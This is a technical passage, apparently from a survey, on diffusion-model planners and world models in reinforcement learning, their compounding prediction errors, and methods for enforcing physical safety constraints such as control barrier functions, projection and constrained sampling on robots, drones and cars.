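A planner such as Diffuser generates the actions itself. A world model predicts the states that follow from a given list of actions, so it can be used to check a plan from any source. A data generator produces synthetic trajectories for training a policy, and nobody has to execute them.

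A model that works well for one of these uses can fail at another. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as the dynamics model inside MPPI, a planner that samples many action sequences and favours the best, the combination performed no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser works because it combines modelling with planning, not because it predicts more accurately. MPPI perturbs actions at random, which may produce sequences unlike any in Diffuser's training data.

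Diffusion World Model is mainly a data generator. It takes the current state, one action and a requested return, then generates the states and rewards that follow. Because it doesn't take later actions as input, it can't predict where a particular action sequence will lead, so it can't be used to check that sequence against a safety limit.

### Trajectory Transformer still chains its predictions

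The Trajectory Transformer (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) also models states, actions and rewards as one sequence. It rounds each number to one of a fixed set of values, called tokens, and predicts each token from those before it. For a simulated walker with 17 state variables and 6 action variables, each time step takes 24 tokens including the reward, so ten steps take 240 sequential predictions. A search extends several promising sequences at once.

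Using the whole history can improve each prediction, especially when the latest observation leaves out part of the state. But every generated token becomes an input for later ones, while ordinary training uses only recorded tokens as inputs. Trajectory Transformer therefore has the same mismatch between training and use as a one-step model trained with teacher forcing.

In a comparison by Janner and colleagues on the D4RL locomotion tasks, Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 and Diffuser 77.5, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Both planners can correct errors by replanning, so the scores don't show which one predicts better over long horizons.

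### Diffusion World Model against one-step models

Ding and colleagues tested whether joint generation helps when the generated data train a value function. For a recorded state and action, their model generates the next seven steps in one run. The training target for the value function $Q$ adds the predicted rewards over the first $H$ steps to the estimated value of the state reached:

$$y=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\hat r_{t+h}+\gamma^H Q\big(\hat s_{t+H},\pi(\hat s_{t+H})\big).$$

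They combined this target with three existing algorithms for learning a policy from recorded data, and compared it with the usual version, which chains a one-step model. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL locomotion datasets, where 1 is expert performance.

| Policy-learning algorithm | One-step model | Diffusion World Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 0.368 | 0.679 | 85% |
| IQL | 0.432 | 0.641 | 48% |
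| Pessimistic Q-learning | 0.537 | 0.610 | 14% |
| Average | 0.446 | 0.643 | 44% |

The reported 44% gain is the average in the last row. The best diffusion version improves on the best one-step version by 26%. Each diffusion score is also the best of 12 combinations of horizon and requested return, while the one-step model had no requested return to tune.

Besides chaining, the two methods differ in the behaviour they generate. The one-step model simulates the current policy, whose actions may be unlike any in the data, while the diffusion model generates behaviour similar to the recordings. This difference alone could make the value estimates more reliable with the diffusion model. Without any dynamics model, TD3+BC scored 0.693 and IQL 0.601, so the diffusion model mostly recovered performance that the one-step model had lost.

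On most tasks in the horizon sweep, the one-step versions did best at a horizon of one or two steps and worse beyond that. Ding and colleagues trained a second diffusion model on 32-step windows to test longer horizons. Its returns, averaged here over the nine datasets, did not fall as the horizon grew.

| Horizon $H$ | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With TD3+BC | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
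| With IQL | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

These returns are a poor guide to prediction error. The average squared error of the generated states was about 0.87 for the 8-step model and about 4.8 for the 32-step model. Ding and colleagues scale each state variable to spread evenly between −1 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/3, and the three robots have 15 state variables on average. If the errors are on that scale, always predicting zero would give an error of about 5.0. Squared error favors a constant prediction over random samples, but the comparison suggests that a policy can learn from trajectories that are plausible without being accurate.

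The only direct comparison of errors used 8-step sequences from one dataset, which mixes data from a half-trained walker and an expert one. Step 1 is the given state, so step 2 is the first prediction.

| Step | One-step model, squared error | Diffusion World Model, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.49 | 0.51 |

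The one-step model was more accurate up to step 4, and the diffusion model was more accurate from step 5 onwards, even though only the one-step model received the later actions. The diffusion model may not have needed them, because only two policies produced the data, which makes the first state and action a good guide to what comes next. The standard deviations are about as large as the errors, so the result needs repeating on other data.

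Ding and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with a transformer that predicts the steps in order. The average score fell from 0.66 to 0.48, and they attribute the drop to chaining. They tried three requested returns per dataset with the diffusion model but only one per robot with the transformer, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

### Generating data for the current policy

As a policy improves, data resembling its old behaviour become less useful. Rigter, Yamada and Posner's policy-guided trajectory diffusion, or PolyGRAD (2023), generates trajectories that the current policy would produce. It starts with random states and actions. In each pass, the network denoises the states and rewards using the current actions, and PolyGRAD then moves the actions towards those the policy makes likely in these states. The states and actions converge together, so the policy influences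 every action without a step-by-step simulation.

Rigter and colleagues reported that their diffusion model, which generates all the steps of a trajectory together, predicted short trajectories with less error than most chained one-step models, but long ones with only comparable error. A diffusion model that generated one step at a time did about as well on short trajectories but required more computation. Some of the short-range improvement therefore comes from diffusion rather than from generating the steps together.

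PolyGRAD follows the policy but does not account for how good the resulting trajectories are. A reward guide like Diffuser's can fix this, but it counts only the reward inside the generated window. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a three-step window in which the guide wrongly favours a route that earns more within those steps over one that leads to a reward of 10 just afterwards.

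They instead guide with the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the policy's average return from that state. The advantage therefore includes rewards beyond the window. An exponential guide follows the gradient of the summed advantages. A sigmoid guide multiplies each step's gradient by $1/(1+e^{A})$, which is 0.95 at an advantage of −3 and 0.05 at 3. This gives the most weight to the steps with the lowest advantages, so an overestimated advantage does less harm.

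The table gives the final returns after 1.5 million steps in the real simulator. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential advantage guide | 3,329 | 4,865 | 3,794 | −3.90 |
| Sigmoid advantage guide | 3,268 | 4,642 | 3,845 | −3.87 |
| PolyGRAD with reward guide | 3,354 | 4,188 | 3,778 | −3.96 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.48 |

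The exponential guide beat the reward guide by 16% on HalfCheetah, but the differences on the other tasks were small. The abstract's claim of a twofold margin holds only against PPO and TRPO, two model-free methods. Foffano and colleagues did not report prediction errors, so the gains show that better guidance helps but can't be used to judge whether compounding error changed.

### What joint generation does to compounding error

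Janner and colleagues claim that Diffuser avoids the compounding errors of one-step models. This is true in a narrow sense within a window, because no finished prediction becomes the input for the next. Distant states can still be harder to predict, and Ding and colleagues found that their model's error grew with the horizon.

Better planning scores are weak evidence that whole-trajectory models reduce compounding error. In three maze tasks, Diffuser averaged 119.5 and MPPI averaged 16.2, even though MPPI used the true dynamics and so made no prediction errors. MPPI's search failed because the only reward was at a goal hundreds of steps away. Diffuser avoided that search by filling in a path between the start and the goal.

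When Diffuser acts as a planner, compounding can reappear during execution. Let a plan contain states $\hat s_t$ and actions $\hat a_t$, and let $f$ be the true dynamics. The mismatch at each step is

$$\delta_t=\big\|\hat s_{t+1}-f(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)\big\|.$$

If a controller executes the actions without correction, the distance $e_t$ between the planned and real states satisfies

$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\delta_t,$$

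where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true system. This is the same recursion as for a one-step rollout. With a mismatch of 0.01 and $L=1.1$, the cart can again end up 0.16 from its planned position after ten steps. Every planned state may look realistic, because the error lies in the connections between them.

A world model that takes the actions as given does not create this mismatch in the same way. Its error at step ten is that of a ten-step prediction from a true state, as with a direct model. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

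### Neighbouring states that no action can connect

A planned trajectory can contain jumps between states that no action could produce. A cart with a top speed of 2 m/s, sampled every 0.1 seconds, can move at most 0.2 m between samples. A plan that puts it at 0.50 m and then at 0.85 m in consecutive samples is impossible, although the cart could occupy either position. The denoising loss discourages such jumps only as part of an average over the whole trajectory matrix, and overwriting states or following a reward gradient can create new ones.

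Generating only states does not solve the problem, because an inverse dynamics model still outputs an action for the impossible pair of states, and that action may look normal. The real cart then falls short of its planned position, and the next planned state is even further away.

Engineers can look for these jumps by starting a simulator from each planned state, applying the planned action for one step and measuring $\delta_t$. Without a simulator, they can use an accurate one-step model, whose errors don't accumulate because each check starts from a planned state. A large mismatch is a reason to reject the plan, even if all of its states stay within the limit.

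### Optimism in random systems

Guidance towards high reward changes the probability of whole trajectories, including the parts the planner can't control. Suppose half the recorded trips take a safe road and earn a reward of 2. The other half take an icy shortcut, where the vehicle is equally likely to hold the road and earn 3 or slide off and earn −5. The shortcut earns −1 on average, so the safe road is better.

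Diffuser's guidance is meant to multiply each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its total reward. About 58% of the generated plans would then take the shortcut, and fewer than one in a thousand of those would show the vehicle sliding off. Conditioning on a return of 3 is worse, because every plan takes the shortcut and shows the vehicle succeeding, when in reality half end off the road. Each plan that ends off the road is a missed violation, even if the model has learned the recorded data perfectly.

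An advantage guide with correct values does much better here. The safe road has an advantage of 1.5 and the shortcut −1.5, so the exponential version chooses the safe road 95% of the time. Some optimism can remain over several steps. The proof by Foffano and colleagues shows that the guide also favours trajectories through states where the available actions differ widely in value, and luck may determine whether the system reaches those states.

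The locomotion simulators are deterministic once started, so scores on them are a weak test for this problem. Ding and colleagues requested returns above those in most of their data. This usually improved results, although the actual return did not always match the request. Requesting such high returns would be much riskier on a system with large random disturbances. A safer test is to run the planned actions many times under different disturbances and count the violations.

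### Joining windows and replanning

A model trained on 8-step windows predicts seven new states per run. To generate 100 steps, the program can start each window from the last state of the previous one. This takes 15 windows, 14 of which start from a generated state, so predictions are chained again, but every seven steps instead of every step. If the state omits something such as velocity or the robot's intended direction, the next window may also continue with a different motion. Overlapping the windows by several steps gives the next window more information, but also passes on any errors in the overlap.

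Frequent replanning limits both this drift and the mismatch during execution, but diffusion makes it slow. Ding and colleagues needed 0.031 seconds on one GPU to generate a batch of 128 eight-step trajectories with only three denoising passes. At the same speed per pass, 100 passes would take about a second, while a robot controlled 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds per decision. A single pass was faster, but its average squared error was 2.8, compared with 0.87 for three passes.

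Janner and colleagues speed up planning by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again, instead of starting from pure noise. On a walking task, this cut the number of denoising passes to a tenth with only a small loss of return. Because the new plan stays close to the old one, a planner should probably start from pure noise after a sudden change, such as a slip or a new obstacle.

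Using the diffusion model only during training shifts computation from acting to training. With TD3+BC, Diffusion World Model matched Decision Diffuser's average score, and its policy took 1.6 seconds per episode to compute actions, compared with 7.5 for Decision Diffuser. But training the policy took about eight times as long as with a one-step model.

### Diffusion Forcing

Diffusion Forcing, which Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines diffusion with step-by-step generation. During training, it draws a separate noise level for each time step, whereas ordinary trajectory diffusion uses the same level for the whole trajectory. The network therefore learns to denoise sequences in which some steps are clean and others are noisy. Teacher forcing corresponds to the case where the past is clean and the next step is completely noisy.

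The program can then finish the near future first and leave later steps uncertain. With two noise reductions per step, a three-step plan could develop like this:

| Pass | Noise in step 1 | Noise in step 2 | Noise in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The program can extend the sequence beyond the training length by adding new noisy steps at the end. When it feeds generated steps back in as input, it can label them as slightly noisy. The network has learned to rely only partly on such inputs, so small errors in them do less harm. In Chen and colleagues' video experiments, this kept long rollouts stable where the usual alternatives diverged.

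Like adding noise to a one-step model's inputs, this makes the chained predictions more robust, but it doesn't train the model on its own mistakes.

### Self Forcing

Self Forcing, which Huang, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025 for video generation, trains a model on its own outputs. During training, the model generates each frame, or short block of frames, from the ones it has already generated, as it will in use. A loss then compares the distribution of the finished videos with that of the target videos.

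Comparing distributions avoids the flaw that Huszár found in scheduled sampling. In the example of the coin that is flipped once, a loss on whole videos need not penalize either heads or tails, as long as the coin stays as it landed in each video and both outcomes appear equally often.

Generating whole videos during training would normally need a lot of memory, so Huang and colleagues use only a few denoising passes per frame, backpropagate through just one of them, and stop gradients from flowing back into earlier frames. Like the pushforward trick, this exposes the model to its own outputs without backpropagating through the whole rollout.

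For control, the loss would also have to include the actions, as with professor forcing. Even then, a rare collision may barely change a distribution loss. The original experiments measured video quality and speed, and did not test whether a planner using the model would violate fewer constraints.

Work on long videos still combines diffusion with chaining. After the chapter on Diffusion World Model, Ding's thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns to video models that generate one frame or block at a time and carry a recurrent memory from each to the next. Joint generation works well for a short window, but a longer horizon still requires a model that can continue from its own output.

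## Enforcing constraints on diffusion-generated plans

A diffusion planner learns to imitate recorded behaviour. Its training loss does not include constraints that appear later, such as a new obstacle, so engineers have to enforce them when the planner generates a plan. They can reject finished plans that violate a constraint, condition the planner on low constraint violation, steer the plan away from violations during denoising, or correct it after each denoising pass.

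All these methods change the plan, but safety depends on what the system does when it executes the plan. Planned violations (generated states that break the limit) need to be counted separately from executed violations (real states that break it). A system can break the limit while executing a plan with no planned violations, and a system that replans often may never reach the planned states that break it.

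### Filtering finished plans

The simplest method generates several plans, discards those predicted to exceed the limit and executes the best remaining one. MPDiffuser, the method in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025), draws 16 samples and uses learned networks to estimate their cost and reward. The paper tests it on DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe behaviour from recorded data, using cost budgets of 20, 40 and 80, with 60 trials per budget. It reports high returns within the budgets, compared with six baselines.

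Filtering fails when nearly every sample is unsafe. If each sample independently has a 99% chance of breaking the limit, all 16 will break it 85% of the time. Drawing more samples helps, but it also gives the filter more wrong predictions to choose from. In the MPDiffuser paper's test of ranking samples from the planner alone, the score rose from 62 to 91 as the number of samples grew, then fell to 66. The paper attributes the fall to plans that the real system could not follow.

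### Conditioning on a cost budget

An engineer can also give the denoising network a cost limit as an input, as Decision Diffuser does with a requested return. One model can then handle several cost limits. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conditions on the cost limit and uses a separate gradient to raise reward. Pursuing reward tends to raise cost, so the method adds a trajectory-relabelling step to offset this.

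A planner should request a smaller budget as the system uses up its allowance. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a budget-conditioned policy and recalculates its budget from the remaining allowance and steps. If a robot has used 12 of its 20 units, it can use at most 8 more. A planner that kept requesting 20 could bring the total to 32.

The DSRL benchmark measures executed cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) explains that DSRL counts a policy as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, meaning that its cost does not exceed the limit. As with any expected-cost budget, a policy can stay within the limit on average and still have a few severe failures.

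Conditioning also doesn't guarantee that a plan will satisfy the constraint. Requesting a low cost can produce plans that depend on luck rather than safe actions, just as requesting a high return did in the example of the icy shortcut. If sliding off costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a third of the plans generated by requesting zero cost will take the shortcut. Half of those will slide off, so one plan in six will violate the constraint when executed.

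### Control barrier functions

Most of the remaining methods use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is negative exactly where the state is unsafe. For a cart that must stay below position 1.00, a natural candidate is the clearance, $h=1.00-\text{position}$. In discrete time, every step must satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

The clearance can therefore shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step, and if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. With $\alpha=1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the cart slow down as it approaches the limit.

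Suppose the cart starts with $h=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.2$. The constraint allows the clearance to fall to 0.40, then 0.32, and after ten steps to $0.5\times0.8^{10}\approx0.05$. A plan that reduces the clearance this quickly passes every check and ends with the cart at about 0.95. If the execution error is 0.1, the cart reaches about 1.05 and breaks the limit. Reducing $\alpha$ only delays the problem. At $\alpha=0.05$, the clearance can fall to 0.30 after ten steps and 0.02 after sixty. A separate safety margin is needed to allow for execution error.

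The definition also requires that, from every safe state, some available action satisfies the condition. Clearance alone does not meet this requirement if the cart has momentum. A cart at 0.95 that moves at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² needs 0.28 m to stop, so no action can keep it below 1.00. A valid barrier function for this cart has to subtract the stopping distance from the clearance.

### Adding a safety gradient during denoising

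Diffuser's reward gradient pushes a plan towards higher reward, and a safety gradient can push it away from a limit in the same way. Let $p_{\text{safe}}(\tau^i)$ estimate how likely the noisy plan $\tau^i$ is to be safe. The program adjusts the network's noise estimate to

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\nabla\log p_{\text{safe}}(\tau^i),$$

where $\bar\alpha_i$ is the noise schedule and has nothing to do with the barrier's $\alpha$. Removing this adjusted noise moves the plan in a safer direction.

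*Safer Trajectory Planning with CBF-guided Diffusion Model for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied such a gradient to six-second drone manoeuvres among three to five spherical obstacles. A successful plan had to avoid every obstacle, stay within 2 m of a reference path and end within 1 m of the target. The table gives results on 200 test trajectories for a model that did not receive the obstacles as input. The exponential and logistic versions are two ways of calculating $p_{\text{safe}}$ from the barrier condition.

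| Guidance | Plans that collide | Mean error from reference | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 0.36 m | 1.0% |
| Exponential, strength 2,000 | 46.5% | 0.57 m | 47.5% |
| Exponential, strength 4,000 | 8.5% | 0.69 m | 67.0% |
| Logistic, strength 4,000 | 0.0% | 0.98 m | 42.0% |

The last row has no planned collisions but a lower success rate, probably partly because of how success is defined. Unguided plans stayed close to the reference and almost always collided, so the reference paths must usually run through or near the obstacles, and a wide detour counts as a failure. When the model did receive the obstacles as input, guidance reduced collisions from 12% to 2%, but success was only 31.5%. The paper's conclusion reports an average success rate of 92.4%, well above every rate in this comparison. The results tables don't include computing time.

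Yang and colleagues measured collisions at the generated positions, not along the path of a drone tracking them. Even if a drone tracks the plan perfectly, checking ten positions per second can miss a collision. At 5 m/s, consecutive positions are half a metre apart. If two of them lie on the surface of a sphere with a 0.5 m radius, the straight line between them passes up to 7 cm inside it.

Guidance can also make a plan harder to execute. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) tested a point mass controlled by its acceleration. With a form of guidance called PDG, the planned path followed the reference closely, but executing the planned controls produced a substantially different path. A second form, DCG, nearly eliminated the plan's mismatch with the dynamics, and the planned and executed paths nearly coincided.

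### Projecting each denoising pass

A gradient makes plans more likely to be safe but does not guarantee it. Projection enforces the constraint by replacing an unsafe plan with the nearest plan that satisfies it.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, combine this idea with a barrier function. Let $x_k$ be the planned state at time $k$, and let $u_k$ be the rate at which denoising changes it. At every pass, SafeDiffuser solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that alters $u_k$ as little as possible while satisfying

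$$\nabla b(x_k)\cdot u_k+\alpha\big(b(x_k)\big)\ge0,$$

where $b$ is the barrier function and $\alpha(\cdot)$ is now an increasing function. The condition moves unsafe planned states into the safe set over a finite number of passes and keeps them there. An earlier version, *SafeDiffuser* (2023), gives a proof that this holds "with almost probability 1".

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, object that SafeDiffuser enforces the barrier over denoising passes rather than over time in the executed trajectory. Suppose a plan places the cart at 0.80, 0.95, 1.10 and 1.15, with 0.1 seconds between positions. Successive passes can move the last two positions back to the limit of 1.00 while satisfying the barrier condition throughout. The finished plan stays within the limit, but it requires the cart to slow from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s within one interval, a deceleration of 10 m/s². With brakes limited to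 4 m/s², the real cart stops at about 1.23.

Correcting each state separately can also leave part of the plan stuck at an obstacle's edge, a failure called a trap. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) shows an example in an obstacle-avoidance task. SafeDiffuser's relaxed-safe and time-varying-safe variants are meant to reduce this problem.

*Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (DPCC, 2024) projects plans onto trajectories that satisfy a dynamics model as well as the limits on states and actions. This rules out the cart's impossible stop if the model is correct. *DDAT* (2025) also projects during training, correcting the network's output before comparing it with the recorded trajectory.

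Projecting onto the dynamics too early in denoising can degrade the plan. The network never sees very noisy trajectories that obey the dynamics in training, so projecting at high noise gives it unfamiliar inputs. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion* attributes degraded, uneven plans to this mismatch. DDAT avoids it in training by projecting only when the noise is low. The joint method instead steers the whole denoising process, which reduces violations overall but does not guarantee that any single plan is safe.

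### Solving a constrained sampling problem

Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, look for the distribution of plans $q$ that is closest to the learned distribution $p$ and satisfies the constraint on average:

$$\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\tau\sim q}[g(\tau)]\le0.$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and $g$ is positive when a plan breaks the constraint. Building $g$ from the barrier condition between neighbouring planned states makes it apply over planned time, which is part of the answer to the objection to SafeDiffuser. As in Decision Diffuser, an inverse dynamics model supplies the action, and the planner starts again after each action.

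They compare three samplers. The projected sampler moves the plan into the safe set after every pass. The primal-dual sampler uses only gradients:

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log p(\tau)-\lambda\nabla g(\tau)\big)+\sqrt{\beta}\,z,\qquad\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda+\eta\,g(\tau)\big),$$

where $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the step sizes and $z$ is random noise. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows as long as the plan breaks the constraint, which strengthens the push towards safety, and shrinks once the plan is safe. The augmented Lagrangian sampler adds a penalty on the squared violation.

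The main tests limit a joint's angular velocity in two simulated robots, Hopper and Swimmer. The table gives the mean total violation over ten random environments.

| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed | Seconds per pass, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 | 0.003 |
| Constraint as an input | 1.06 | 1.38 | 8.02 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
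| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested | 0.931 |
| Projected | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.931 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.003 |

The projected sampler's plans never violated the limit on either robot, but the robots still broke it in execution. On Swimmer, the projected sampler had far more executed violations than the two gradient-based samplers, even though their plans were slightly worse. A likely reason is that projected samples gather on the boundary of the safe set, as they do in the paper's two-dimensional illustration, so a small error in the inverse dynamics model is enough to cross it.

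In Hopper, rewards under the constraints were about 1% lower than Diffuser's, and the rate of violations during execution fell from 4.8% to between 0.1% and 0.4%. On Swimmer, the two gradient-based samplers also raised reward, from 57 to between 86 and 89. Zhang and colleagues left SafeDiffuser out of the execution tests, arguing that it applies only to planning. However, SafeDiffuser derives the control signal from the safe plan, so the most useful comparison is missing.

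The time needed to solve an optimisation problem depends on the constraint. On Hopper, 20 passes at 0.93 seconds each would take almost 19 seconds, far too long for replanning after every action. In a simple maze, where Zhang and colleagues checked only the plans, projection took 0.011 seconds per pass, SafeDiffuser took 0.121 and the augmented Lagrangian sampler took 0.002. Projection and SafeDiffuser removed all planned violations, while the augmented Lagrangian sampler left a total of 0.002, compared with 7.3 for Diffuser.

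In the third set of tests, the planner had to steer a ball around a moving obstacle without being given the obstacle's future motion. The violation rate during execution was 38% for Diffuser, 33% with the constraint as an input, 26% with projection and about 2% for each gradient-based sampler. The gradient-based samplers also earned more reward than Diffuser, but they took 0.013 to 0.021 seconds per pass, compared with 0.010 for Diffuser. The results are encouraging, but the test covers only ten environments, and the barrier function uses only the obstacle's current position.

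The theory behind the gradient-based samplers guarantees only convergence to a local optimum as the number of passes goes to infinity, and the constraint holds only on average. Half the plans could therefore violate the constraint with $g=1$ if the other half had $g=-1$. Zhang and colleagues note that replacing $g$ with its positive part prevents this. Their approach to execution also assumes that an inverse dynamics model exists and that actions have no limits, so it does not cover the cart with weak brakes.

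### PC-Diffuser

Ku and Lyu's PC-Diffuser checks the motion a car would make while following the plan. At each denoising pass, it estimates the finished plan and simulates a tracking controller following it, using a simple model of the car. At each simulated time step, it keeps the controller's steering and changes the speed only as much as the barrier condition requires. It then adds noise to the corrected trajectory and passes it back to the diffusion model, which can adapt the rest of the plan.

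They tested this on nuPlan, a driving benchmark that simulates the other vehicles' reactions. From a standard test set, they selected the 68 scenes in which the original diffusion planner collided. The collision rates below are for executed trajectories. The composite score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Method | Collision rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
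| Gradient guidance | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three variants | 78.6–88.6% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Model-predictive control with a barrier | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser without the car's dynamics | 21.3% | 0.30 |
| PC-Diffuser, correcting only the last pass | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |

The results support the objection to SafeDiffuser, but they don't test it on its own. Even without the car's dynamics, PC-Diffuser had far fewer collisions than any baseline. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from changing only the speed, which keeps the car on a path the diffusion model has learned. The baselines' percentages correspond to 70 scenes instead of 68, but two scenes can't explain the gap in collisions.

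Selecting scenes where the original planner failed also favours any alternative, because the planner failed some of them by chance. The full test set avoids this bias. With PC-Diffuser, the composite score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on that set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a separate set of hard scenes. The selected scenes make up about 7% of the full set, so raising their average score from 0 to 0.59 accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.05 gain. This suggests that PC-Diffuser did not cause many new collisions in the other scenes.

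Correcting every pass takes five times as long as the original planner and allows only two plans per second, so a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between plans. Correcting only the last pass takes 1.5 times as long as the original planner and achieves most of the reduction in collisions. It may be the better choice when time is short.

The formal guarantee doesn't cover every situation in the test. In the proof, a speed of zero always satisfies the barrier condition, so a safe speed always exists, but a real car can't stop within one time step. The formula for the change in clearance also includes only the car's own motion, so it doesn't cover another vehicle driving into a stationary car. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated vehicles that sometimes close in from all sides.

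### D-SafeMPC

Projection with a dynamics model can fail if the diffusion model's plan is so poor that the solver finds no feasible trajectory near it. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *D-SafeMPC* by improving the plan before projecting it. In each of 20 passes, a gradient from a barrier function moves the plan away from obstacles, and another gradient moves it towards the goal. In the last 10 passes, a model-predictive controller then searches for a nearby trajectory that satisfies the dynamics and avoids the obstacles.

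They tested the method on a simulated robot arm in one scene with fixed obstacles and three with moving ones. The table gives the share of trials in which the arm reached the goal and satisfied every safety constraint during execution. For methods with several versions, it gives the best result in each scene.

| Method | Fixed obstacles | Moving 1 | Moving 2 | Moving 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 5% | 20% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
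| CoBL, gradients only | 5% | 10% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Correcting only the finished plan | 70% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| DPCC | 90% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| D-SafeMPC | 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

Goal success and safety need separate figures, as CoBL's results show. With fixed obstacles, it reached the goal in every trial but satisfied all the safety constraints in only 5%. DPCC did best in that scene, but its lead of 90% to 80% is only two trials out of 20. D-SafeMPC did best in all three scenes with moving obstacles. The number of independent trials is unclear because some of the rates are impossible with 20 pass-or-fail trials. For example, 87.5% would be 17.5 successes.

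The comparison suggests that the guidance matters more than repeated projection. DPCC projects during many passes, but with moving obstacles its best version was at most five percentage points better than correcting the finished plan once. Adding both gradients produced a larger improvement. Sayar and colleagues plot computing times for the fixed-obstacle scene, where D-SafeMPC took less time per decision than the other methods that use model-predictive control, but Diffuser was much faster than any of them.

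The results depend on the controller being given the dynamics and every obstacle's future position over the planning horizon. Sayar and colleagues also ran the method on a real arm with fixed obstacles, but set the arm's relative dynamics factor to 0.05 to minimise tracking error. That experiment shows that the planner works on real hardware when tracking is very accurate, but does not show whether it tolerates errors at normal speed.

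### When a local correction is not enough

All these corrections keep the result close to the original plan. This works well if a path clips the corner of an obstacle, but if the obstacle blocks the whole corridor, the nearest safe path may stop in front of it. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) therefore changes the route before correcting its details. Its planner has an extra input that determines the type of behaviour, such as passing above or below an obstacle. The method first adjusts this input to increase clearance, then uses a barrier function to correct any remaining violations.

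### The assumptions behind each guarantee

No method here guarantees safe execution without further assumptions about the system.

| Method | What it guarantees | What safe execution also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Plans pass the predicted-cost check | Accurate cost estimates and plans the system can follow |
| Budget conditioning or gradient guidance | Nothing about an individual plan | Success in practice, which only tests can establish |
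| SafeDiffuser | Every planned state satisfies a known constraint | Feasible motion and perfect tracking |
| Constrained Diffusers, projected | Every planned step satisfies a known barrier condition | Accurate inverse dynamics and sufficiently strong actuators |
| Constrained Diffusers, gradient-based | The average constraint holds in the limit of infinitely many passes | A strict version of the constraint, enough passes and accurate inverse dynamics |
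| PC-Diffuser | The modelled drive satisfies the barrier condition | A correct car model, sufficient braking and no other vehicle closing in |
| DPCC and D-SafeMPC | The trajectory satisfies the modelled constraints if the solver succeeds | Correct dynamics, correct obstacle forecasts and perfect tracking |

Most barrier corrections are hard to compute when the dynamics are available only as a simulator that gradients can't pass through. Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, stop denoising once the plan's general route is set. They then use an evolutionary search that scores candidate plans by running the system model and penalizes those that break the barrier condition. This search needs no gradients, but the plan's safety still depends on the simulator's accuracy.

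## Setting safety margins from long-horizon error

A planner can allow for the gap between a plan and its execution by stopping short of the limit by a distance that covers its prediction error. Control engineers call this constraint tightening. For a cart that must stay below position 1.00, the planner requires

$$\hat x_k+m_k\le 1.00\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,N,$$

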